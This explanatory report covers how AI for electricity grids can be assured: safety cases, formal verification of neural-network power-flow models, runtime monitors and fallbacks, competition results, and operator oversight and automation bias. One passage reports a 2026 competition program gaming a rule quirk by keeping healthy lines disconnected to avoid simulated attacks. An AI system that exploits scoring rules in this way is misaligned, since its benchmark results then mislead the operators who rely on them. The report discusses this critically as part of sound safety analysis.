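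Nuclear and aviation regulation both start from the fact that a system's hazards arise from its surroundings. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but approves software only as part of a function in a particular aircraft. Similarly, a model that forecasts electricity demand could not have a certificate valid in every control room, because the danger of an error depends on how much reserve the network has.

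Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a guard, a separate component that checks the AI's output, when an answer is hard to find but easier to check. A network with 30 switchable lines, for example, has more than a billion possible arrangements. Software can check one proposed arrangement by simulating it with each possible equipment failure, without searching the rest.

Guards are harder to build for open-ended work such as writing advice, where nobody can fully define a correct answer. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the guard may then need AI too, and want it to differ from the main system and be demonstrably more reliable. But a guard that uses AI is another learned component that has to be assured, so their approach works best where the guard can check outputs against physical laws, as it often can on a grid.

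### Looking for reasons to doubt

Writers of a safety case can end up collecting only favourable evidence. To counter complacency and confirmation bias, Bloomfield and Rushby ask them to attach written doubts, called "defeaters", to any part of the argument. The writers must refute each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Suppose a grid company claims that a guard will block any command that would raise voltage too far. A defeater might be that the guard and the AI read the same faulty voltmeter. The company could respond by giving the guard its own meter.

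They also ask how much each piece of evidence should change the assessor's confidence. Suppose an assessor thinks a forecasting model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. In a mild year, a safe model has a 99 percent chance of making no dangerous error and an unsafe one has a 95 percent chance, so a mild year without such an error should raise the assessor's confidence that the model is safe only from 50 to 51 percent. If the model also passes a test on difficult days that a safe model passes 90 percent of the time and an unsafe one 5 percent, confidence should rise to about 95 percent.

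By Bloomfield and Rushby's standard, reviewers of a finished case should be unable to conceive of any new information that would change their judgement. Reviewers can also meet this standard because they lack imagination. In Spain, security studies rated the network as secure hours before the 2025 blackout, and a defeater about a rapid rise in voltage would have helped only if someone had thought to write it. Bloomfield and Rushby see a role for "counter-cases", or arguments that a system is unsafe. A grid company could commission one from engineers who had no part in the design.

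### Diversity and layered defence

Nuclear plants use several layers of protection. A control system keeps the reactor within its normal range, a limitation system intervenes if conditions drift too far, and a shutdown system stops the chain reaction. The later layers have simpler tasks, which makes them easier to assure. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same principle to AI, so a learned component would belong in the outermost layer, with conventional protection behind it.

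Suppose a learned controller lets the temperature drift too far once a year, the limitation system fails to respond 1 time in 100, and the shutdown system fails 1 time in 1,000. If these failures are independent, all three layers fail together once in 100,000 years. But if both protective systems use the same temperature sensor, and it reads too low 1 time in 1,000, the plant has an accident about once in 1,000 years.

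Diversity, the use of components with different designs, reduces such shared failures. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov write in *Mitigating potential deviations* that its benefit depends mainly on how strongly the failures are correlated. Because this benefit is hard to measure, Bloomfield and Rushby think that adding a diverse second system probably improves safety more than it improves confidence in the safety case.

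A very simple guard partly avoids this problem, because engineers may be able to argue that its logic contains no faults. If they are 99 percent confident of that, and the AI issues a dangerous command 1 time in 100, the chance that faulty guard logic lets one through is at most 1 in 10,000, even if a faulty guard would miss every dangerous command. Engineers would still have to account separately for sensor and hardware failures.

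### Comparison with the grid

A reactor's safe state is shutdown with continued cooling, because the fuel still produces heat after the chain reaction stops. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent, because its flight controls must work until landing, even if the pilots switch off the autopilot. A grid is more like an aircraft in this respect, but it has to run continuously, so engineers disconnect and repair one part at a time while the rest keeps running. Any fallback for a learned controller therefore has to take over without interrupting the supply.

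Grid practice also involves less outside approval, since ordinary relays and control-room software do not go through the review required for remedial action schemes. A company that followed the nuclear example would write a safety case covering the AI, its guards and its operators before using it. If it followed aviation, it would approve the AI for one function on one network and reassess it before using it elsewhere.

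| | Nuclear (Britain) | Aviation (Europe and United States) | Grid (North America) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | ONR assesses the operator's safety case | EASA or the FAA certifies the aircraft, including its software | A reliability coordinator reviews remedial action schemes; utilities choose most other equipment |
| Evidence needed | Good development practice and independent assessment; for AI, mainly the protection around it | Failure targets set by severity and traceable requirements; EASA proposes AI assurance for learned functions | For remedial action schemes, studies showing that the network survives a failure to act or an unwanted action |
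| After a change | Impact analysis and retesting; Adelard expects complete revalidation of a retrained model | Developers verify the affected software again; a retrained model needs new learning assurance | A functional change to a scheme needs a new review; the rules do not specifically address retraining |
| Safe state | Shutdown with continued cooling | On the ground; none in flight | Disconnection for a single line or generator; none for the whole network |

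## Neural networks with proven worst-case limits

A mathematical proof about a neural network can cover every input in a stated range, not just those tested. Such proofs are therefore the strongest evidence of predictability available for learned software. Power engineers have used them mainly on neural networks that imitate optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the lowest-cost generator outputs within the grid's limits. The proofs often allow for far larger violations of those limits than testing had found, and they hold only for the grid model used in the proof.

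### Optimal power flow and its learned substitutes

Suppose a city needs 100 MW. A cheap generator can produce up to 70 MW and an expensive one up to 50 MW, so the lowest-cost solution is to take 70 MW from the cheap generator and 30 MW from the expensive one. On a real grid, the calculation must also keep every line below its limit and every voltage within its range. AC optimal power flow uses the full circuit laws, which are nonlinear and make the lowest-cost solution hard to find. DC optimal power flow, a common simplification, assumes constant voltages and treats line flows as linear.

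A company that wants to study 10,000 possible versions of the next day, hour by hour, needs 240,000 solutions. A neural network trained on solved examples can calculate generator outputs directly from demand, often hundreds of times faster than a conventional solver. But its answers are approximations, so they may exceed what a generator can produce or overload a line.

### Turning a neural network into constraints

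Many of these neural networks consist of units called ReLUs (rectified linear units). Each unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z, then outputs y = max(0, z). If z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, engineers can replace the unit with four linear constraints and a variable b that must be 0 or 1:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ ub
- y ≤ z − l(1 − b)

When b = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, which satisfies the second only if z is not positive. When b = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, which satisfies the first only if z is not negative. The constraints therefore reproduce the unit exactly. An optimisation program can search all permitted inputs for the one that causes the largest violation of a limit, and if it completes the search, no permitted input can cause a larger one.

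A neural network with one unit can be solved by hand. Suppose it sets the cheap generator's output p for a demand d between 60 and 100 MW, using y = max(0, d − 72) and p = d − 1.25y. An engineer who tests it at 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 MW gets outputs of 60, 70, 70, 67.5 and 65 MW, all within the generator's limit of 70 MW.

Here z = d − 72, so l = −12 and u = 28. If b = 0, then y = 0 and d is at most 72, so p = d can reach 72. If b = 1, then y = d − 72 and d is at least 72, so p = 90 − 0.25d, which is also largest at d = 72. The worst case is therefore 72 MW, which is 2 MW above the limit and occurs at a demand the engineer did not test.

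A neural network with 150 units has up to 2¹⁵⁰ combinations of zeros and ones. Programs avoid trying them all by using a method called branch and bound, which discards whole groups of combinations that cannot produce a worse violation than any found so far. The time needed can still grow steeply with the number of units.

### The first proofs for power systems

Andreas Venzke and Spyros Chatzivasileiadis, then at the Technical University of Denmark, first obtained guarantees for neural networks that classify whether a power system is secure. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to DC optimal power flow on seven test systems with 9 to 300 buses (points where lines, generators or customers connect). Each load could vary independently between 60 and 100 percent of its maximum. The neural networks had three layers of 50 units and were trained on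 80,000 solved examples and tested on another 20,000.

The average error in generator output was below 1 percent of the generators' range on every system. The proven worst cases were much less reassuring:

| Test system | Average violation of generator limits in tests (MW) | Worst violation in all 100,000 examples (MW) | Proven worst case (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 0.07 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 57 buses | 0.24 | 4.2 | 23.7 |
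| 118 buses | 8.21 | 149.4 | 997.8 |
| 300 buses | 15.33 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 |

On the 118-bus system, the worst case equals 23.5 percent of the maximum total load. For the 57-bus system, the proofs showed that no permitted demand could make the neural network overload a line. The computation took about five minutes on average on a laptop.

The worst cases lay at the edges of the permitted range. On three of the systems, narrowing the range of each load to 68–92 percent of its maximum cut every worst case to less than a fifth of its original size. Venzke and colleagues therefore suggest training the neural network on a wider range than the one in which it will operate. Above 100 percent, the optimal power flow problem often had no solution without disconnecting customers, so they left out that range and their guarantees do not cover such emergencies.

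The proofs also have a gap. To save time, Venzke and colleagues fixed b for units that were always on or always off in the 100,000 examples, which was more than half of the units. A unit that was off in every example might still switch on at an extreme input, and the search would then miss that input. Fixing only the units whose calculated bounds rule out switching would close the gap.

Proving how far the cost of a neural network's answer could exceed the lowest possible cost was harder, and the searches for the 162- and 300-bus systems did not finish within three hours. The original method used a long list of extra conditions to define the cheapest solution. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) showed that the program can instead compare the network's answer with any workable solution, because maximizing the cost difference leads to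 the cheapest solution anyway.

### Faster proofs on larger grids

Newer verifiers mostly use bound propagation, which places each unit's output between straight lines and carries these bounds through the neural network. In the one-unit example, y is never less than z, so p is at most d − 1.25(d − 72). This upper bound is largest at d = 60, where it is 75 MW, so the violation is provably at most 5 MW. But y is also never less than 0.8z, and using this line instead gives an upper bound of 72 MW at every demand, which is the true worst case. Verifiers search for good slopes automatically and divide the problem into smaller pieces if the bound is still too high.

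Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, applied this method to grids of 57 to 793 buses. During training, they also penalised high bounds on violations, using versions of the bounds that are quick to compute. They say they were the first to verify all the operating limits for AC models this large. Verifying here means obtaining a guaranteed upper bound on each type of violation, which may be well above zero.

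They compared two designs. One predicts only the generators' outputs and voltages, and a conventional program then calculates the state of the rest of the grid. This balances supply and demand exactly, but the verifier cannot analyze the program's repeated calculations, so the proof covers only the generators. The other design predicts the voltage at every bus, from which the verifier can derive line flows and generator outputs by algebra. The table gives results for the second design on the 793-bus grid, with voltage violations as a fraction of nominal voltage.

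| | Ordinary training | Training with the worst-case penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Largest voltage violation in 5,000 tests | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Proven ceiling on voltage violations | 53.0 | 0.35 |
| Average match to active power at individual loads | 89.5% | 84.9% |
| Average match to reactive power at individual loads | 81.7% | 72.0% |
| Training time | 19.9 hours | 28.3 hours |

The proven ceiling fell by a factor of about 150, while the largest violation in the tests rose. The earlier ceiling of 53 times nominal voltage probably reflects loose bounds more than the neural network's actual behaviour, so much of the improvement may come from a model that is easier to analyse. After penalised training, the true worst case lies between 0.05 and 0.35 times nominal voltage. On a 400-kilovolt grid, a violation of 0.35 would be 140 kilovolts beyond the limit, and Giraud and colleagues accept that the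 figure may have to be reduced before wide use.

Any set of voltages implies a certain consumption at each bus, and the consumption implied by the predicted voltages differed noticeably from the actual demand. This matters because the proof limits only the predicted voltages, while the real grid would settle at voltages that fit the real demand. Engineers can cut an excessive generator setting back to its maximum, but they cannot do the same for a line flow or a voltage that follows from the physics of the grid.

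The verifier stopped each search after 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the larger ones, so more computing time might lower some of the proven limits. *E-Globe* (2026) describes a verifier that pairs a proven limit on the worst case with an actual input that comes close to it. Such a pair would show how much of a high limit reflects real danger.

### Trusting the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs and sometimes give wrong answers. α,β-CROWN, the tool that Giraud and colleagues used, won the 2026 edition of an annual competition for verifiers (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). It solved 3,164 problems in the main track, and the organisers marked one of its results as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such results.

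Anyone can check a reported violation by running the neural network on the input in question, but when a verifier reports that no violation exists, users have to trust it. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check. Until then, a grid company could run two independently written verifiers and accept a limit only if both confirm it.

Rounding is a smaller problem. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to a limit can change from one machine to another. A company could allow for this by proving a slightly stricter limit, such as 69.9 MW for a 70 MW generator.

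The competition includes AC optimal power flow problems with up to 402 inputs. The task is to determine whether changes in load around a known workable state can cause a violation larger than a set tolerance. These problems were in the secondary track because fewer than half of the participants voted to include them in the main one.

### Correcting the output

Engineers can also correct the neural network's mistakes before anyone uses its output. In the city example, suppose the network's output is 80 MW from the cheap generator and 20 MW from the expensive one. Cutting the first to its limit of 70 MW leaves the city 10 MW short. Projection instead finds the pair of values closest to the original that satisfies every limit and meets demand, which is 70 MW and 30 MW.

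An exact projection requires a new optimisation for each answer, which can be slow on a large grid. A faster repair first applies the generators' limits and then moves every generator the same fraction of the way towards its maximum. After the cut to 70 MW, the shortage is 10 MW and the expensive generator has 30 MW of unused capacity, so it moves one third of the way to its maximum, from 20 to 30 MW. In *Optimization Learning*, Van Hentenryck (2025) calls models with such built-in repairs "trustworthy by design".

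That trust extends only to the limits the repair enforces. The repair in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) guarantees generator limits and overall balance, but not line limits. The model allows lines to be overloaded and adds a heavy penalty to the cost for each overload.

They added a cost check that runs with every answer. A second neural network calculates a lower bound on the cost of any possible solution. If the proposal costs 101 and the bound is 100, the proposal costs at most 1 percent more than the best solution. If the gap exceeds the user's tolerance, a conventional solver takes over. This combination of monitor and fallback is called runtime assurance, and TR 5469 also describes it. A large, avoidable overload would normally fail the check because its penalty adds to the cost,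 but a small one could pass.

On a model of the European grid with 9,241 buses, the neural networks answered 240,000 cases in 0.64 seconds, compared with 711 seconds for a conventional solver with its work split perfectly among 24 processors. Including the cases that went back to the solver, the combined system was about 925 times faster with a 1 percent tolerance, but 64 to 82 times faster with a 0.5 percent tolerance. The conventional solver takes about 0.07 seconds per case on one processor, so the added speed is valuable for large studies but would make little difference to an operator who needs one such answer every five minutes.

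Klamkin and colleagues argue that judging these models by their proven worst cases is too pessimistic, since very bad answers are rare and a check can catch them. This is convincing for costs, because the fallback prevents expensive answers from taking effect, but less so for line overloads, which the repair does not rule out.

### Safety filters for learned controllers

A controller acts repeatedly, so an action that is within limits now can leave the system with no safe action later. A safety filter checks each proposed action against a model of the system and, if necessary, replaces it with the nearest action that keeps the system inside a safe region.

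For example, engineers might require voltage to stay below 420 kilovolts and allow each action to use at most half the remaining margin. At 412 kilovolts the margin is 8 kilovolts, so the next action may raise the voltage to 416 at most. If a learned controller proposes an action that would raise the voltage to 418, the filter reduces the action. The controller can still approach the limit, but the largest step it may take shrinks as it gets closer.

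The guarantee requires an accurate model of how actions affect voltage and proof that at least one acceptable action exists in every state of the safe region. Finding such a region is difficult for complex systems. Researchers sometimes train a neural network to describe it, then use a verifier to prove that the region contains no forbidden states and that the system cannot leave it. The nine control tasks of this kind in the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe have only two to six state variables, while even a small grid has hundreds.

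| Method | Guarantee | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search (Venzke and colleagues) | The largest violation in the input range | Minutes before use for limit violations; over three hours for some cost questions |
| Bound propagation (Giraud and colleagues) | A ceiling on violations, possibly far above the true worst case | Up to five minutes per search before use, and up to 42% more training time |
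| Repair and cost check (Klamkin and colleagues) | Generator limits, balance and a maximum cost gap | Microseconds per case in large batches, plus a conventional solution when the check fails |
| Safety filter | The system stays in a safe region if the model is accurate | A small optimisation before each action |

### What the proofs assume

A proof limits how large a violation can be but not how often violations occur, which has to be estimated by statistical testing. The proof applies only to a set range of demand, and a few lines of ordinary code can reject any input outside it. If demand rises over the years, the code will reject more and more cases, and the company will have to train and verify a new model.

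Bad measurements are harder to handle because they can lie within the permitted range. If a faulty meter reports 80 MW when customers are using 95 MW, a repaired output will meet every generator limit and match the reported demand, but leave the grid 15 MW short. The state estimator detects some of these errors, but in 2003 MISO's estimator used an incorrect model of the grid.

The proofs by Venzke and colleagues also assume a fixed arrangement of lines, so a limit proven for the intact grid no longer applies once a line trips. Each proof takes about five minutes, so separate proofs for the loss of each of the 186 lines in the 118-bus system would take some 15 hours. Proofs for every pair of lines would take about two months on one laptop, although many computers could share the work. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) uses one neural network for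 many line outages, but still calculates a separate bound for each outage. A company could prepare these proofs in advance and switch to a conventional solver whenever the grid entered a state they did not cover.

More computing cannot make up for equipment missing from the model. Optimal power flow describes a steady state and normally leaves out the protection settings of inverters, the electronic devices that connect solar plants and batteries to the grid. In the 2025 Iberian blackout, the Granada transformer tripped while the voltage on its transmission side was within every official limit. A neural network proven to keep transmission voltages below 420 kilovolts could have met its guarantee at that moment without preventing the blackout.

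### When many operators use AI

A proof about one neural network also does not cover what happens when several act on the same grid. Suppose two companies share a line that can carry 100 MW. Each has a controller proven to send no more than 60 MW, on the assumption that the other sends 40 MW. If both send 60 MW, the line carries 120 MW even though both controllers stay within their proven limits.

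In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated a different kind of interaction. In their model, generators choose how much power to produce, and aggregators choose how much to take for their customers. Each tries to maximise its own payoff, which falls when total supply and demand do not match. At every step, the model cuts off some operators' communications and picks one operator at random to reconsider its choice. That operator is more likely to make a better choice but can still make a bad one.

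The researchers gave AI to one, three, six, ten or twelve operators of each type, and in other settings to six generators only or six aggregators only. They ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps. They tested four possible advantages of AI separately: a wider range of choices, more frequent decisions, more reliable communications and a greater tendency to pick the best option.

Only the wider range of choices caused trouble. Operators without AI could make only small changes to their current level of production or consumption, while those with AI could jump to any level. Overall performance was the sum of the operators' payoffs minus the penalty for mismatch, and values near zero were best. With one or three AI users of each type, the final average was about −15,000. As the number rose to six and beyond, more runs fell towards a stable level of about −4.5 million.

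Performance collapsed because operators with AI occasionally made a large and very bad change, which the next operator often could not compensate for. Bad choices by operators without AI had small effects that were easy to correct. When AI users were also restricted to small changes, performance did not collapse, but it settled at about −970,000, much worse than with a few unrestricted AI users.

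These results are weak evidence about real grids. The simulations used no actual AI system, and in those that went wrong, "AI" meant only freedom to make large moves. The researchers could not fully reproduce the earlier model on which they built theirs, and their version of it also tended to fall to the lower level even with no AI users. The model has no line overloads or cascading failures. RAND's summary for general readers says that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves, but the working paper does not model such confusion and says that those operators steadied the system.

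Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight, or confining AI to less critical roles. Their simulations did not test human oversight, but they do support limiting how far an AI system can change its output in one step. A grid operator could enforce such a limit with ordinary code. The operator could also require each company using the shared line to prove that its controller is safe as long as the other company stays within an agreed allowance. Allowances of 50 MW each would protect the line, but would leave capacity unused whenever one company needed less than its share.

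## AI that advises control-room operators

Grid companies usually leave the decision to a person when nobody can prove that an AI system's output is safe, as TenneT does with GridOptions, its tool for relieving congestion. This gives operators authority over the result, but they also need information, time and skill to control it. TenneT's trials show that its operators can use the tool comfortably, but not that they would notice bad advice, which experiments in aviation suggest people often miss.

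### Relieving an overloaded line

When a line is overloaded, an operator can pay some generators to produce less and others to produce more, which is expensive. Changing the connections inside a substation can also relieve the overload, and it costs almost nothing. Lines, generators and customers connect to busbars, heavy conductors that join everything attached to them. Many substations have two busbars, and operators can divide the equipment between them.

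Suppose two power stations, producing 90 and 110 MW, feed a substation from which two lines run to a city. Line 1 can carry 100 MW and line 2 can carry 120 MW. With everything on one busbar, the lines' electrical properties determine how the power divides, and line 1 is overloaded because it carries 120 MW while line 2 carries 80 MW. If the operator puts the smaller station and line 1 on one busbar, and the larger station and line 2 on another, the lines carry 90 and 110 MW and neither is overloaded. But the failure of either line would then cut off a power station.

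Each of the four connections can go on either busbar, which gives 16 assignments but only 8 different arrangements, because swapping the two busbars changes nothing. Only one of the eight solves the problem. The opposite pairing puts 110 MW on line 1, and the other six either leave the overload unchanged or disconnect a line, a power station or the whole city.

A substation with ten connections has 512 arrangements, and ten such substations together have about 10²⁷. Software can simulate any one of these quickly but cannot try them all. Operators rely on experience to pick a few worth studying, so they may never consider the best one.

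### RTE's competitions

The French transmission operator, RTE, has run a series of competitions called "Learning to Run a Power Network" to find programs that can operate a power network. The first, described in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), ran for six weeks from May 2019 and used a network with only 20 lines. According to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), the winners trained their program to imitate existing decisions, then used reinforcement learning.

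The second competition of 2020 was much harder and attracted more than 300 participants. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes its simulator, Grid2Op, which runs through a week of demand and generation in five-minute steps. At each step, a program receives the state of the whole network and can reconfigure a substation or change generators' output. It can choose from more than 70,000 separate switching actions and can simulate an action before taking it. A line disconnects if it stays overloaded too long, and the run ends as soon as any customer loses supply.

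In the robustness track, an "opponent" also disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the adaptability track, programs had to handle mixes of renewable and conventional generation that were not in their training. Each program scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for doing no better than a program that took no action, 80 for completing the week, and up to 100 for also reducing operating costs. The final score was the average over 24 weeks.

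A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with scores of 59.26 for robustness and 51.06 for adaptability. Its neural network chose among 1,000 actions. The team improved it by generating many variants and keeping the better ones, which added about 10 points. The leading programs still left nine of the 24 weeks in the robustness track unfinished, mostly in winter, when demand is high.

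The runner-up in the adaptability track scored 49.32 without machine learning. It simulated a fixed list of 200 useful actions and took the most promising one. The ten leading programs in each track all ran simulations before acting, so none relied on a trained model alone.

Marot and colleagues describe some of the winner's moves as seemingly superhuman, which makes the program attractive as an adviser but hard to supervise. Another leading program made as many as 15 reconfigurations in a row, across up to seven substations. An operator asked to approve the first step would have to understand the other 14 to judge it. At one step every five minutes, the sequence would take more than an hour, and the forecast might change in that time.

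By 2022, a leading method was a tree search modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero (*Learning to Run Power Networks*, 2026). It is still unclear how much machine learning improves performance. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues describe an entry to the 2026 competition that completed 189 of 208 test weeks using only optimisation and short simulations (*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, 2026). They also tried several learned components and found no measurable benefit.

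Part of that result came from a quirk in the rules. The 2026 opponent cancelled an attack on a region if one of the lines it could attack there was already out of service, so the program kept one such line in each region disconnected. In 764 practice runs, turning this tactic off raised attacks from 62 to 2,378 and cut completed weeks from 706 to 679. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that the tactic depends on the rule. On a real grid, disconnecting healthy lines would remove spare capacity and would not protect against a storm. A control room that bought an adviser based on its score alone could get recommendations like this.

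The competitions were also easier than real operation in some respects. Programs saw the complete state of the network, without the missing or wrong readings that misled operators in 2003. In 2020 and 2021, the opponent disconnected one line at a time, always from the same ten. Research on disturbances is at an early stage. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) reports a test on a 14-bus grid in which a program survived about 95 percent as long as usual when a second program disturbed it with a probability of 20 percent. That average is reassuring, but the paper also identifies weak points that operators would need to know about, namely particular lines and one substation's load reading.

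### Asking for help in time

An AI adviser that sometimes fails is more useful if it warns the operator beforehand. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2021 competition that RTE and its partners held on this problem. The competing programs ran the network themselves but could raise an alarm when they predicted trouble, identifying which of three areas it would affect.

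Programs could raise only a limited number of alarms because human attention is limited. Each alarm used one unit of an "attention budget", which refilled by 1.5 units a day and could never exceed three. The ideal alarm came 35 minutes before a blackout, early enough for an operator to study the problem. Alarms less than ten minutes or more than an hour before the blackout did not count. A program lost a third of the points for naming the wrong area and scored −200 for a blackout without a valid warning. Alarms made up 30 percent of the total score.

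| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks completed, out of 24 | 16 | 16 |
| Blackouts with a valid warning | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Valid warnings that named the right area | 1 | 0 |
| Blackouts where the best warning came too late | 3 | 3 |
| Blackouts where it came too early | 0 | 1 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |

The figures for the right area follow from the published scores. An operator who trusted the nine valid warnings would have looked in the wrong place eight times. At 0.63 a day, the winner would have raised roughly 80 alarms over the simulated weeks, five of them useful. Some of the others probably marked real dangers that the program then resolved, but an operator could not have told them apart when they arrived.

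Marot and colleagues also tested a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded. The rule gave a valid warning in 14 of 24 scenarios when used with a program that took no action, but in only 10 when used with one that actively relieved overloads. Adding a simulation of possible line failures raised these figures to 21 and 13. The second program's failures were harder to predict because it dealt with the obvious problems and failed for more complicated reasons. Better advisers may therefore fail less often but with less warning to operators.

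No operators took part in this competition. The attention budget was a formula, and the 35 minutes was the organisers' estimate of how long a person would need.

### AI4REALNET and TenneT's operators

AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for electricity, rail and air traffic networks, runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million. TenneT and RTE are partners. CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists six use cases across the three kinds of network.

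The project's framework, set out in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), describes three ways for people and AI to work together. In the first, the AI gathers information and suggests actions, but a person carries them all out. In joint decision-making, both can observe, decide and act, and they must keep each other informed. In full AI control, the AI performs simple tasks on its own while a person coordinates them and can take back detailed control after a fault.

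GridOptions offers only the first, for congestion up to 24 hours ahead. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say it still needs measures of its uncertainty, robustness and reliability, and that TenneT should not consider more advanced forms of cooperation until the tool has been shown to have these qualities. They also propose letting operators enter their own plans and compare them with the tool's.

TenneT has tested the tool on all eight senior operators who use it, as Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) report in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks in the control room, such as finding the overloaded hours and opening a suggested plan. Four made no mistakes, two needed help only at the end, and two needed help more often. The average score was 90 out of 100. Their trust in AI tools, measured by questionnaire, was a moderate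 69.

Three of the eight then carried out larger tasks freely. They rated their workload at 0 out of 100 and the tool's usability at about 92. Viebahn and colleagues had chosen two of them because they did very well in the first round, so these ratings are probably biased in the tool's favour. The sessions were also calm, and the researchers note that results might have differed under more stress.

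The last steps in the expected sequence were to open the substation drawing and check exactly which switches to move. Operators sometimes skipped these steps because they already knew the answer. That may be sound expertise, but an operator who had stopped checking the tool's advice would skip them too. The trial included no cases in which the tool gave poor advice, so its results cannot be used to distinguish between the two.

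More recent work concerns how operators could direct the AI. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, asked TenneT operators to think aloud during two control-room sessions. Forecasts become more certain as real time approaches, but there is less time to use them. The researchers therefore propose a different kind of cooperation for each period:

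| | Day ahead | Same day | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | High | Medium | Low |
| Time pressure | Low | Medium | High |
| Aim | Explore plans for different forecasts | Prepare a set of plans to use in stages | Find one plan quickly |
| Operator's main part | Identify patterns and compare scenarios | Set priorities and refine the plans | Limit the search, then choose |

During real-time operation, for example, an operator might tell the software to search only one region and finish within five minutes. This gives the operator more influence than being able only to accept or reject a finished plan. But the design proposal includes no test of whether operators make better decisions this way.

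The project has also built a software platform, AINETUS, that combines Grid2Op, an operator's screen and a function that predicts when an AI system is about to fail. The project planned to combine these parts on a computer at RTE in April 2026 (Bessa, 2026, *AINETUS*). According to CORDIS, the project's evaluation plan has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, and includes protocols for measuring workload and trust. Measuring trust is useful only alongside the quality of the advice, because high trust in bad advice is dangerous.

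### What NERC expects of the operator

NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations is the main North American statement on the subject. It is guidance rather than a mandatory standard, and its central principle is that the operator has the final say. It distinguishes three modes: active control, in which the AI operates equipment; co-pilot, in which it works alongside the operator; and decision support, in which it informs the operator's own choice.

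The operator's final say is much weaker in active control than in decision support, unless the AI's actions are easy to reverse. With decision support, the operator can ignore the AI and work as before, but in active control they can only override an action the system has already started. Grid2Op, for instance, blocks further changes to a substation for about 15 minutes after each one to avoid wearing out equipment. An operator under a similar restriction could not immediately undo a bad reconfiguration.

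NERC also lists four requirements for joint work between people and machines. The standard list in research on such teams, from Gary Klein and colleagues in 2004, is an agreement to pursue a common goal, the ability to predict each other's actions and to redirect each other, and a shared understanding of the situation. A program that makes 15 unexplained moves does not meet the prediction requirement. GridOptions gives operators little ability to redirect it, because information flows mainly from the tool to the operator. Shared understanding is hard to check from the screen alone, because a tool using an outdated model of the grid can present its plans as clearly as one using a correct model.

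The white paper warns that operators can start approving recommendations out of habit. If an operator receives 20 recommendations a shift and 1 in 100 is bad, a bad one arrives every five shifts on average. If the AI improves so that only 1 in 1,000 is bad, a bad one arrives every 50 shifts on average, which is several months of work. Each correct recommendation in between reinforces the habit of approving quickly.

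### Automation bias and loss of skill

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. People may miss a problem because the machine did not report it, as FirstEnergy's operators did in 2003, or they may follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. An approval button addresses only the second kind, because if the AI misses an overload, the operator has no recommendation to reject.

Measurements from grid control rooms are scarce. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for measuring trust and workload when operators receive machine-learning advice on possible equipment failures, but it reports on only one pilot participant. The best-known figures come from aviation research. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students did a simulated flying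 task with or without a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without the aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

Those percentages should not be applied directly to grid operators, who are experienced, work in teams and have more time than someone flying an aircraft. The comparison with unaided students still shows that an aid can make people worse at a task they could do well alone.

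Operators may also lose awareness of the situation. An operator who works out how to relieve an overload has to learn which lines are heavily loaded, what maintenance is under way and which generators can respond, but one who only approves the AI's solution can skip most of this. If the AI then stops working, that operator has to learn all of this while the problem is getting worse. A ten-minute warning is therefore less useful to an operator who has been approving plans all day than to one who has been making them.

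Skills fade over a longer period. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with various levels of automation. Their ability to scan instruments and fly by hand was mostly intact. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. This is worrying for control rooms, where nearly all of the operator's skill consists of such tasks.

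### Four remedies

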